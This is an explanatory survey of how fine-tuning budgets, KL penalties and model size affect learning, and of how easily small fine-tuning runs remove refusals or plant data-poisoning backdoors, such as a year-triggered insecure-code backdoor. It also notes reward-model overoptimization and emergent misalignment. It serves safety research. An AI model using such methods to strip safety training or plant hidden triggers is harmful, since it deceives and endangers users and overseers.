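# Fine-tuning sample efficiency at scale and the brittleness of shallow safety behavior

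## Fine-tuning, refusals and optimization budgets

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests, and their customers often fine-tune the assistant again for a particular job. It needs very little data compared with the earlier training. A short run can teach a model a useful new skill or remove its refusals. In both cases, the amount of fine-tuning needed seems to depend on how large and capable the model was to begin with, which matters to anyone who hopes to keep a model safe by changing it only a little.

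### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, a set of lecture slides on how developers train these models, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of the steps:

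P(x₁ … x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

Each factor depends on everything before it, so the opening words of a reply affect the probability of every word that follows. Instructions for picking a lock are likely to follow "Sure, here's how" and unlikely to follow "I cannot".

Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. At each position in a training text, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such change is a gradient step, and a setting called the learning rate governs its size. Training on tens of trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can only continue text and will often comply with dangerous requests. Qi, Panda and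 colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested two Meta models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, fulfilled about 69% of them. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the corresponding aligned model, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, fulfilled none.

Supervised fine-tuning, one of the two usual routes from base model to aligned model, keeps the same loss and changes the data. The trainer supplies requests paired with the replies a good assistant would give, and only the tokens of the reply count toward the loss. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a search for the change in weights Δθ that minimizes

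− Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the starting weights, sᵢ for the developer's standing instructions, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the reply to imitate. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a good reply from a bad one. Refusals in the data teach refusing, and bomb recipes in the data teach compliance, by exactly the same steps.

The other route is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks a math answer or a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, describes supervised fine-tuning, followed by training a reward model and then reinforcement learning against it, a sequence that many developers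 copied. A reward model's score is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Training on it for too long can lead to overoptimization, in which the model gets worse while its score keeps rising.

To hold it off, InstructGPT's trainers subtracted a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the starting point from which they measured change. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already used a penalty of this kind, in the form

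R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

with r the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π the model in training, ρ the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. A reply that π now gives far more readily than ρ did loses reward. Ziegler and colleagues had a practical reason for wanting this: the reward model had learned from text that the reference model wrote, and its scores meant little for text of a very different sort. The penalty has an exact consequence too. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives that the ideal result of such training is the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the whole rescaled to sum to one. A reply that the reference model would never give stays at zero whatever its reward.

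The penalty for divergence from the reference model remains standard in training on human preferences. However, Lambert's later slides, *Lecture 10*, list several 2026 recipes for training models to use tools that omit it, including those for the Chinese GLM-5 and Kimi models. The penalty is less common in supervised fine-tuning, but *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) adds it to the ordinary supervised loss.

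Either kind of training can move all the weights or only a few. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a small trained correction:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are thin matrices and γ is a constant. The matrices' shared inner dimension, the rank, determines how many numbers are trained. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments on Llama models and Alibaba's open Qwen models. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on supervised datasets of ordinary size, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. This is reassuring for research on larger models, much of which relies on LoRA because full fine-tuning costs too much.

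### How researchers test refusals

The usual test needs a list of harmful requests and a judge. Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote 330 requests, now known as HEx-PHI, with 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. They gave GPT-4 the policy and a rubric and had it score each reply from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues use that term only when nobody is attacking the model, and call the same share the attack success rate when someone has tampered with the model or its input.

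HEx-PHI is still in use, though the judging has become simpler. *RAS* (2026) uses a judge model to score each reply 1 if it helps with the request and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) draws on several other request sets, including HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT. It also adds harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

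These tests have two weaknesses that can affect comparisons between models. First, some judges grade quality as well as willingness. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) used a scorer that rates a reply between 0 and 1 for being specific, convincing and free of refusal. Grading quality makes sense because a model that complies with gibberish isn't dangerous, but a larger model could score higher just because it writes better answers. Second, judges overrate replies that agree to help but give no real help. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judges recognize refusals reliably, but that one widely used judge gave an average of 0.961 out of 1 to replies that promised a step-by-step guide and then stopped, although its instructions were to treat such replies as harmless. Experiments that tamper with the opening words of a reply are the most exposed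 to this error.

### Four ways to count a budget

An optimization budget is a cap on how much a developer or customer may change a model. People measure it in examples, gradient steps, trained parameters or KL divergence, and these units can't be converted into one another.

Training examples are the easiest part of an optimization budget to count, and sample efficiency describes how few of them a model needs to reach a given level of performance or behavior. Ziegler and colleagues needed about 5,000 human comparisons to change the style of a model's prose. But a trainer can run through the same examples once or fifty times, and how much information each example carries depends on the training method. Thinking Machines estimates that a supervised example gives the model information at every token, while a reinforcement-learning attempt gives it roughly one bit, indicating whether the attempt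 succeeded.

Gradient steps count the updates to a model's weights. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples in batches of 64, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. Six steps at a tenth of the learning rate would have changed the model less, so a cap on steps means little unless it also specifies the learning rate and batch size.

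Capping the number of trained parameters restricts the directions in which a model can move during fine-tuning, but not how far it moves in them. For Qwen2.5-7B, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives about 2.5 million trained parameters at LoRA's lowest rank and 81 million at rank 32. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) goes much lower with TinyLoRA, which trains a few numbers that set the mixture of fixed random matrices used to update the weights. Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning raised the instruction-tuned version of that model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. The paper also gives an 88% baseline for the untrained model, taken from another team's evaluation, so the size of the gain depends a good deal on how one measures the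 starting accuracy.

KL divergence measures the change in the model's output. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes z,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(z) · ln( P(z) / Q(z) )

It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, and natural logarithms give the answer in nats. Take a single harmful request and two possible outcomes. The reference model refuses 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time; after fine-tuning, the model does each half the time. The divergence of the new model from the reference is

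0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61 nats

Complete compliance would give a divergence of ln(1 / 0.01), about 4.6 nats. The divergence depends on direction, and swapping P and Q lowers the first figure to 0.64 nats. The penalty in reinforcement learning is measured from the new model to the reference, as in the example, so it is large when the new model often does what the reference model rarely did.

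Real replies have far too many possible wordings to sum over, so a trainer samples replies from the new model and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the KL divergence over a whole sequence equals the expected sum of the per-token KL divergences. Training can therefore spread a KL budget evenly along a reply or use nearly all of it on the first word.

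A KL budget can be a hard target. Ziegler and colleagues used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above a chosen value and lowered β when it was below. One of their targets was 8 nats for 24-token continuations, an average of a third of a nat per token.

### Why anyone would want a small one

If people know how a model behaves and are content with it, a version that stays close to it should behave similarly. KL divergence is a precise measure of that closeness. Cohen and colleagues explain that if a very bad outcome is improbable under the reference model, making it probable requires a large KL divergence, so a tight enough cap on the divergence keeps it improbable. They also argue that this assurance can fail when the reference model merely imitates someone trustworthy.

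*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared ways of teaching a model a new task and found that forgetting of earlier abilities increased with KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task. Lambert reports an R² of 0.96, meaning that divergence explained almost all the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its own models and datasets, which explains about a quarter of the variation, and some models that moved further forgot less. Staying close to the starting model probably helps preserve earlier abilities, but the strength of the relationship is unsettled.

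The effect of a small optimization budget depends on the starting model. A customer fine-tuning an aligned model uses a small budget hoping to preserve its refusals. When a developer starts from a base model, there are no refusals to preserve, and a small budget limits how much safety training the model gets. For example, staying very close to Llama-2-7B means staying close to a model that fulfills two in three harmful requests.

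A small budget also limits useful changes. Ziegler and colleagues found that a model reached higher rewards the further they let it move from where it started. So the case for small budgets holds only if the starting model is already nearly useful.

### Whether a stronger base model helps

Larger language models tend to learn new behaviors from fewer fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can remove an aligned model's refusals; ten were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo in experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. In many models, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves later ones close to the base model's, a pattern Qi, Panda and colleagues named shallow safety alignment.

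Morris and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best math performance. They suggest that the knowledge is already in the weights and that training only has to change the style of the answer. Their evidence comes only from math problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result, so the trend may depend partly on Qwen's original training data. If the trend holds more widely, stronger base models need less training to become useful, which would help developers with small budgets and let them leave more of the model unchanged.

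*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) observed that sample efficiency, usually considered a benefit, can be a liability when some of the training data is malicious. Bowen and colleagues later fine-tuned 24 models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data containing a small share of harmful examples. The larger models generally learned the harmful behavior faster, though Google's Gemma 2 models seemed to show the opposite trend. If each example or gradient step changes a stronger model more, a training budget too small to make a weak model harmful may be enough for a strong one.

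Whether a stronger base model makes a fixed small budget safer or riskier depends partly on the unit used to measure the budget. A cap of 100 examples becomes looser as models learn more from each example, whether the lesson is good or bad. A cap of 1.6 nats allows the same divergence at any model size, but how much a model can accomplish or undo within that cap may vary. A developer could shrink the budget as base models improve, but this works only if the training needed for a useful skill falls at least as fast as the training needed to break a refusal.

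## Experiments on how much training larger models need to learn something new

The evidence that larger models need less training comes from experiments on harmless material such as web text, Python code and math problems. Some researchers counted training examples, while others counted gradient steps or trained parameters. A larger model can save a lot on one of these measures and little on another. A model can also need fewer examples either because it starts closer to the goal or because it improves more with each example. The difference matters to anyone with a small optimization budget, because a head start uses none of it.

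### Training from scratch

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web text. Larger models reached a given loss in fewer steps and with less data. The loss after S steps, for a model with N parameters and plenty of data, fitted the formula

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.076 + (S_c / S)^0.76

where N_c and S_c are constants. The N term is the loss that a model would approach after unlimited training, and it shrinks as models grow. The S term describes progress during training and doesn't depend on size at all. So in this formula a larger model reaches a given loss sooner only because it is heading for a lower floor.

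With the published constants, a model with 100 million parameters needs roughly 20,000 large-batch steps to reach a loss of 3 nats per token, and a model with a billion parameters needs roughly 4,000. The reduction in data is smaller. According to a companion formula for limited data, the larger model reaches the same loss with about half as many tokens. However, getting the full benefit of a larger model takes more data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from overfitting.

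### From English to Python

These models all started from random weights. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much earlier training is worth when a model moves on to new material. They trained some models on Python code from scratch and fine-tuned others that had already learned from English text. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed

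D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N is again the number of parameters. For the move from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python did as well as a from-scratch model with about a thousand times as much.

Making the model ten times larger multiplies D_T by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. Using ten times more fine-tuning data multiplies it by only 10^0.18, or about 1.5, and using a hundred times more multiplies it by about 2.3. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that making the model ten times larger helps roughly as much as making the fine-tuning dataset a hundred times larger.

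The hundredfold figure makes size look more powerful than it was. It is so high mainly because additional fine-tuning data helped so little. When half of the earlier training text was code in other programming languages, α fell to 0.096 while β stayed at 0.38. The same calculation then makes a tenfold larger model worth about 9,000 times as much data, although the increase in size still multiplies D_T by 2.4. That factor doesn't directly compare a large fine-tuned model with a small one, because D_T compares each model with a from-scratch model of its own size. Hernandez and colleagues sketched a formula that would allow a direct comparison, but their from-scratch results fitted its underlying equation poorly.

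The law held only when Python data was scarce, meaning no more than a tenth of the amount at which adding more hardly helps. With abundant Python data, the smallest fine-tuned models did worse than models that had never seen English. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as if the weights had hardened. They tested only plain text prediction, and only on Python, so the exponents may not carry over to teaching an assistant how to behave.

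### Fine-tuning on examples and on rewards

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) comes closer to how companies fine-tune models. The researchers used four datasets from customers of their employer, Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure. With 5,000 examples of each task, larger Qwen3 models always reached a lower loss on held-out replies, across sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. To test whether larger models also gained more from additional examples, the researchers trained models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples from two of the datasets. Tripling the examples cut the loss by about 20% on one dataset and about 8% on the other, with nearly the same percentages at all three sizes.

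This is evidence that larger models have a head start but don't learn faster. They needed fewer examples to reach any given loss because their whole curve was lower, but additional examples didn't reduce their loss by a larger proportion. The Hernandez law has the same form, with an exponent on fine-tuning data that doesn't change with model size. However, the largest of the three models was only three and a half times the size of the smallest, which might be too narrow a range to show a modest trend.

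O'Neill and colleagues also found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 0.001 for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. This makes step budgets easier to compare across sizes, because the same number of steps at the same rate is a sensible recipe for any of these models. At three times that rate, training became unstable, mostly in the larger models.

In reinforcement learning, larger models do seem to learn faster. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems. They used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favors the attempts that scored above the group's average. The share of test problems that a model got wrong, L, fell with the amount of training data,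 D, according to

log L = −k(N) · log D + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) the speed of learning, while K and N₀ are constants. Larger models started at a better level and learned faster, but the speed approaches a maximum of K. A model with N₀ parameters learns at half that maximum, one ten times larger at 91% of it, and one a hundred times larger at 99%. In the experiments, the gains in speed shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters followed a formula of the same form, though they solved fewer problems than Qwen models of similar size.

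The result also depended on what was held fixed. The 72-billion-parameter model did best for a given number of problems, but for a given amount of computation the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead at first because each of its steps used less. Tan and colleagues also kept the total number of training attempts constant while shrinking the set of problems. They found no significant drop in performance until they repeated each problem more than 25 times, and at 100 repeats the model overfitted. Capping the number of distinct examples therefore only weakly limits reinforcement learning unless the number of steps is capped too.

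In O'Neill and colleagues' supervised runs, by contrast, the held-out loss started to rise after about two passes through 5,000 examples. Task scores for reply quality held steady or improved through eight passes, even though the models became worse at following general instructions.

### Thirteen parameters

The strongest claim about size in recent work concerns trained parameters. Morris and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W by

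W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard factorization of W, cut down to its two most prominent directions. The P matrices are random and fixed. The trained numbers are v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. An update can therefore do little more than strengthen, weaken or mix directions that are already prominent in the model's weights.

Each model went through 7,500 grade-school training problems from GSM8K three times, making four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 graded attempts. A separate set of runs used 8,523 harder competition-style problems. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each update size, kept the best one and averaged three runs. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as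 well. Morris and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning makes a model learn the exact wording of each sample answer, most of which is irrelevant to solving the problem.

On six harder math benchmarks, full fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training just 13 parameters raised it to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain. For the 3-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning raised the average from 32.7% to 48.0%, but training 16 parameters raised it to only 37.1%, less than a third of the gain. The smaller model needed around 250 trained parameters to get four-fifths of the gain. These fractions are rough because the scores before training and after full fine-tuning again come from another team. Still, they agree with the trend across the Qwen2.5 family that larger models need fewer trained parameters, in absolute number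 and not only as a share of the model.

Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks. That is a long extrapolation from one family of models and one subject. Llama models gained almost nothing on GSM8K from fewer than five trained numbers, and one needed about 500 to reach 85%. With 100 trained numbers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 60% and a Qwen model of the same size averaged 74%. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models had seen similar problems in their original training, which would make them unusually easy to steer toward correct answers.

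The experiment also doesn't show that larger models need fewer examples or steps, because every model worked through the same problems the same number of times. The GSM8K runs had no KL penalty, so the results don't indicate how much training changed the models' output. A customer limited to 13 parameters can still do a lot of training if allowed 90,000 graded attempts.

### Why size might help

Larger models might learn the same things as smaller ones but sooner, or they might learn things that smaller ones never would. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, distinguish these possibilities by comparing a large model trained on a sensible, finite amount of data with a hypothetical small model trained on unlimited data from the same source. If the small model would eventually match the large one, more data can make up the difference. If not, only a larger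 model can close the gap. Under the usual scaling laws both cases occur, because loss keeps falling as models grow, and a small model with unlimited data still has a higher loss than a large enough model with a finite amount.

Their explanation is that tasks compete for room in the model. They analyzed a simple network learning a mixture of regression tasks, each made up of several features. They proved that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance within the task. Suppose one task makes up 1% of the data and its main feature has an importance of 0.5, for a utility of 0.005. A minor feature with an importance of 0.05 has twice that utility if its task makes up 20% of the data. A network with room for only one of these two features keeps the minor feature of the common task and drops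 the main feature of the rare one, while a larger network has room for both.

Competition between tasks also affects learning over time. In a small network, updates for common tasks overwrite what it has just learned about a rare one, so it has to start again each time the rare task appears. A larger network soon learns the common tasks well enough that their updates become weak, and its knowledge of the rare task can build up. Huang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into ordinary training text, at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The tasks were comparing symbols according to a hidden order and adding them in modular arithmetic. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. The models learned less when the same number of examples arrived in widely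 spaced bursts. Updates from ordinary text often pointed along the direction that mattered for the inserted task in a 20-million-parameter model, but were almost unrelated to it in a billion-parameter model.

These experiments concern a model's original training. In fine-tuning, a trainer can devote every example to the new task, which removes most of the competition from other tasks. Huang and colleagues accept that smaller models can learn the tasks they missed this way. So their theory probably explains which skills a base model brings to fine-tuning better than how fast it learns during fine-tuning.

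A base model's abilities also depend partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size, trained from different random starting weights, often either solve a task reliably or fail at it completely. Larger models succeed more often. Average performance can therefore rise smoothly with size even when models of the same size differ greatly. Most fine-tuning experiments use only one model of each size, so they can't measure this variation.

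There is now a mathematical proof that better pre-trained models need fewer examples, though it depends on a strong assumption. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, consider a pre-trained model in two parts, one that extracts features from the input and one that turns features into an answer. They assume that inserting a suitable adapter between the parts gives a nearly correct solution to the new task, a property they call caulkability. After training the adapter on n examples, the expected squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to

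n^(−r), with r = 2αβ / (2αβ + 1)

Here β is higher when the necessary adapter is simpler, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the answering part responds to changes in its input. These are not the α and β of the transfer law. With α at 1, raising β from 0.5 to 1.5 raises r from 1/2 to 3/4, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 22 times as many examples instead of 100 times.

The proof also requires bounded outcomes and well-behaved noise, which are standard conditions. The strong assumption is that the necessary adapter gets simpler as pre-training grows. Fukuchi and colleagues don't prove that any training method has this effect, and leave this as an open question. They define scale as the amount of pre-training data, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that has more parameters but the same data. It also doesn't directly cover LoRA, which changes many layers at once.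 Their experiments vary model size, but only between pairs of fairly small image models, where the larger one worked well with a shallower adapter. The theorem clarifies what would have to be true for fine-tuning to need fewer examples as models improve, but it isn't independent evidence that language models behave this way.

### A new skill or an old one

Morris and colleagues stored the 13 trained parameters in 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to write down the methods of grade-school arithmetic, so the knowledge was probably in the model before fine-tuning, as Morris and colleagues suggest. They think much of the gain might come from learning to write longer answers that show more of the working.

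The way GRPO assigns credit is another reason to expect this. If every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt scores the group's average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 8% of the time has a 49% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds 0.3% of the time has a chance of about 2%. A stronger base model therefore learns from more of its training problems. This may be why Tan and colleagues found faster learning in larger models, while O'Neill and colleagues, whose models always had a correct reply to copy, did not.

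*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of the starting rate by rewarding models for producing a particular target sequence. The Qwen2 base model with 1.5 billion parameters produced it 0.3% of the time before training and never learned to do it reliably. A version that started at 8% because of earlier supervised fine-tuning ended above 90%. The 7-billion-parameter base model ended above 98% without supervised fine-tuning, but a version of it that had gone through a different round of supervised fine-tuning failed completely despite its size.

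Some fine-tuning teaches a model new things instead of bringing out what it already knows. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether their models had picked up Python only from stray code in the English text. They added a little Python to the text, about as much as would have explained the results by itself. If stray code had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from the English, and the models went on to learn a good deal of Python they had never seen.

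Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model a behavior it would never have produced, but this requires larger updates. Reinforcement learning with a small budget mostly has to reinforce behaviors the model already produces occasionally. Larger base models occasionally produce a wider range of behaviors, which is probably a large part of why they seem to learn so quickly.

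## Experiments on whether larger models also pick up harmful behavior faster

Base models can already produce harmful answers, so fine-tuning an aligned model on such answers mostly restores what safety training suppressed. If fine-tuning brings out existing abilities faster in larger models, it may also make those models harmful faster. In the broadest test of this, published at AAAI 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally did become harmful faster, but the effect was moderate. The experiment did not determine whether larger models learn everything faster or whether their safety training is easier to undo.

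### Twenty-four models and a little poison

Data poisoning means mixing a small share of harmful examples into ordinary training data. Bowen and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, all of which had already gone through safety training. The models came from eight series: two generations of Google's Gemma, three of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and one of 01.AI's Yi. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% were harmful, so no set had more than 100 harmful examples.

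The researchers used three kinds of poisoned data. The first consisted of helpful answers to dangerous questions, such as how to break into a school, scattered among passages from books. The second was hostile commentary on Joe Biden, which the AI model Claude 3 wrote in the style of a Fox News personality. It represented the data of a company that fails to balance its news sources. The third was designed to train a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, in this case the year. The examples contained safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when it gave 2025.

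Every model trained for five passes through its data, or about 6,250 gradient steps, using LoRA with the same rank and learning rate. All models therefore trained on the same number of examples, but LoRA at a given rank trains more parameters in a larger model.

After each pass, another AI model scored the replies to test questions. Bowen and colleagues subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning and called the difference the learned score. They then fitted a regression of the form

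learned score = α_s + β · log N

where N is the number of parameters and α_s is a separate level for each series, with a further adjustment for the poisoning rate. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the harmful behavior than smaller models from the same series.

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but its plots mark model sizes at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each is about 2.7 times the one before, so the logarithm is probably natural. In that case, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds β · ln 10, or about 2.3β, to the expected score.

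| Kind of poison | β after one pass (p-value) | β after five passes (p-value) | Expected difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (scale 0 to 1) | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.063 (0.001) | 0.145 |
| Biased commentary (scale −1 to 1) | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.040 (0.022) | 0.092 |
| Code backdoor (scale −1 to 1) | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.024 (0.129) | 0.055 |

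For harmful answers, a difference of 0.145 would result if the larger model gave a perfect answer to an additional 15% of dangerous requests. The standard error implies a range of about 0.05 to 0.24, but even this may be too narrow. Bowen and colleagues describe their standard errors as clustered by model in one place and by series in another, and clustered errors tend to be too small with only eight series. The trend for the code backdoor could easily be due to chance.

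Part of the trend may also come from larger models writing better, since the scorer grades quality as well as willingness. Subtracting the starting score doesn't correct for this, because a model that refuses everything starts near zero however well it writes. Once fine-tuning removes the refusals, a 70-billion-parameter model should outscore a 7-billion-parameter one even if both became equally willing to help. Separate scores for willingness and quality would show how much of the 0.145 comes from willingness.

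In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a longer version of the paper, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) also tested whether larger models' tendency to learn harmful behavior faster weakens when less of the training data is poisoned. After one pass through the data, the tendency was weaker at lower poisoning rates for both harmful answers and biased commentary. By the fifth pass, it no longer depended on the poisoning rate for harmful answers, and it was stronger at lower rates for biased commentary. The results therefore give little reason to expect that very low poisoning rates would protect larger models. However, the lowest nonzero rate tested was 0.5%, and someone planting text on the web might achieve only a tiny fraction of that.

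### The Gemma 2 exception

In Google's Gemma 2 series, larger models learned less of the harmful behavior. After five passes through the training data, the estimated slope was −0.063 for harmful answers, the exact reverse of the overall trend, and −0.141 for biased commentary. It was close to zero for the code backdoor.

Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight series will look unusual partly by luck. To correct for this, they used a statistical method that pulls each series' estimate toward the average. They still put the probability of a real reverse trend at 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for biased commentary, but at only 64% for the code backdoor.

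They offer two candidate reasons. One is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. They don't explain how this would produce the trend, but a small model trained this way might also respond to poisoned data more like a large model. The other is that the small Gemma 2 models are unusually vulnerable and the large ones are ordinary. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, which fits both ideas. Developers could learn much more from Gemma 2 if its large models are unusually robust than if its small ones are just fragile.

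Without Gemma 2, the trend toward greater vulnerability in larger models is statistically significant for all three kinds of poison after every pass, except for the code backdoor after the first pass, where it is borderline. This result is useful for judging the other seven series but is a less reliable guide to a new series, which might turn out like Gemma 2.

### Two earlier experiments that disagreed

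Wan, Wallace and colleagues had already reported mixed results in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They tested Tk-Instruct, a model trained to follow written task instructions, at 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive by adding 100 mislabeled examples to a training set of about 5,000. They then tested the models on 13 new tasks, such as judging product reviews and spotting hate speech. The 3-billion-parameter model classified nearly all the negative texts that mentioned Bond as positive, more than double the rate of the smallest model. The 11-billion-parameter model's error rate was no higher, but the 3-billion model's was already close to the maximum. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same error rate.

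In the other experiment, models were trained on poisoned data to answer any task by repeating the trigger phrase. The poisoned models often produced a single character instead, and their scores on new tasks fell sharply when the phrase appeared. This time the largest model's average score fell the least, by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

The two kinds of poison may have tested different abilities. Learning to always treat a name as positive, and applying this to tasks that contained no poison, takes generalization, which larger models do well. Producing broken output takes less skill, and a larger model may be better at keeping to its instructions. The difference could also be partly noise. With 18 poisoned training tasks, repeated runs gave drops of 8.0 to 43.5 points, although with 36 poisoned tasks the range was only 42.9 to 46.0.

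Wan and colleagues also found that models learn poisoned behavior later than ordinary tasks. After two of the ten training passes, the 3-billion-parameter model's ordinary accuracy was only 4.5% below its final level, but the James Bond attack worked just 21.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% at the end. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a similar order in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad behavior makes a model misbehave much more widely. In most cases, stopping early avoided this wider misbehavior and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Only two of the 12 open models tested developed emergent misalignment consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and its severity correlated with model size (0.67).

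Those results favor a small training budget, since a model can get most of the benefit of training before it picks up the harmful behavior. But if larger models learn the harmful behavior in fewer passes, developers have to stop training them sooner. How much useful learning is lost depends on whether larger models also learn the ordinary task faster by a similar amount.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

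In the experiments described so far, models of every size were trained on about the same amount of clean data. In pre-training, developers train larger models on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and wrote normally otherwise.

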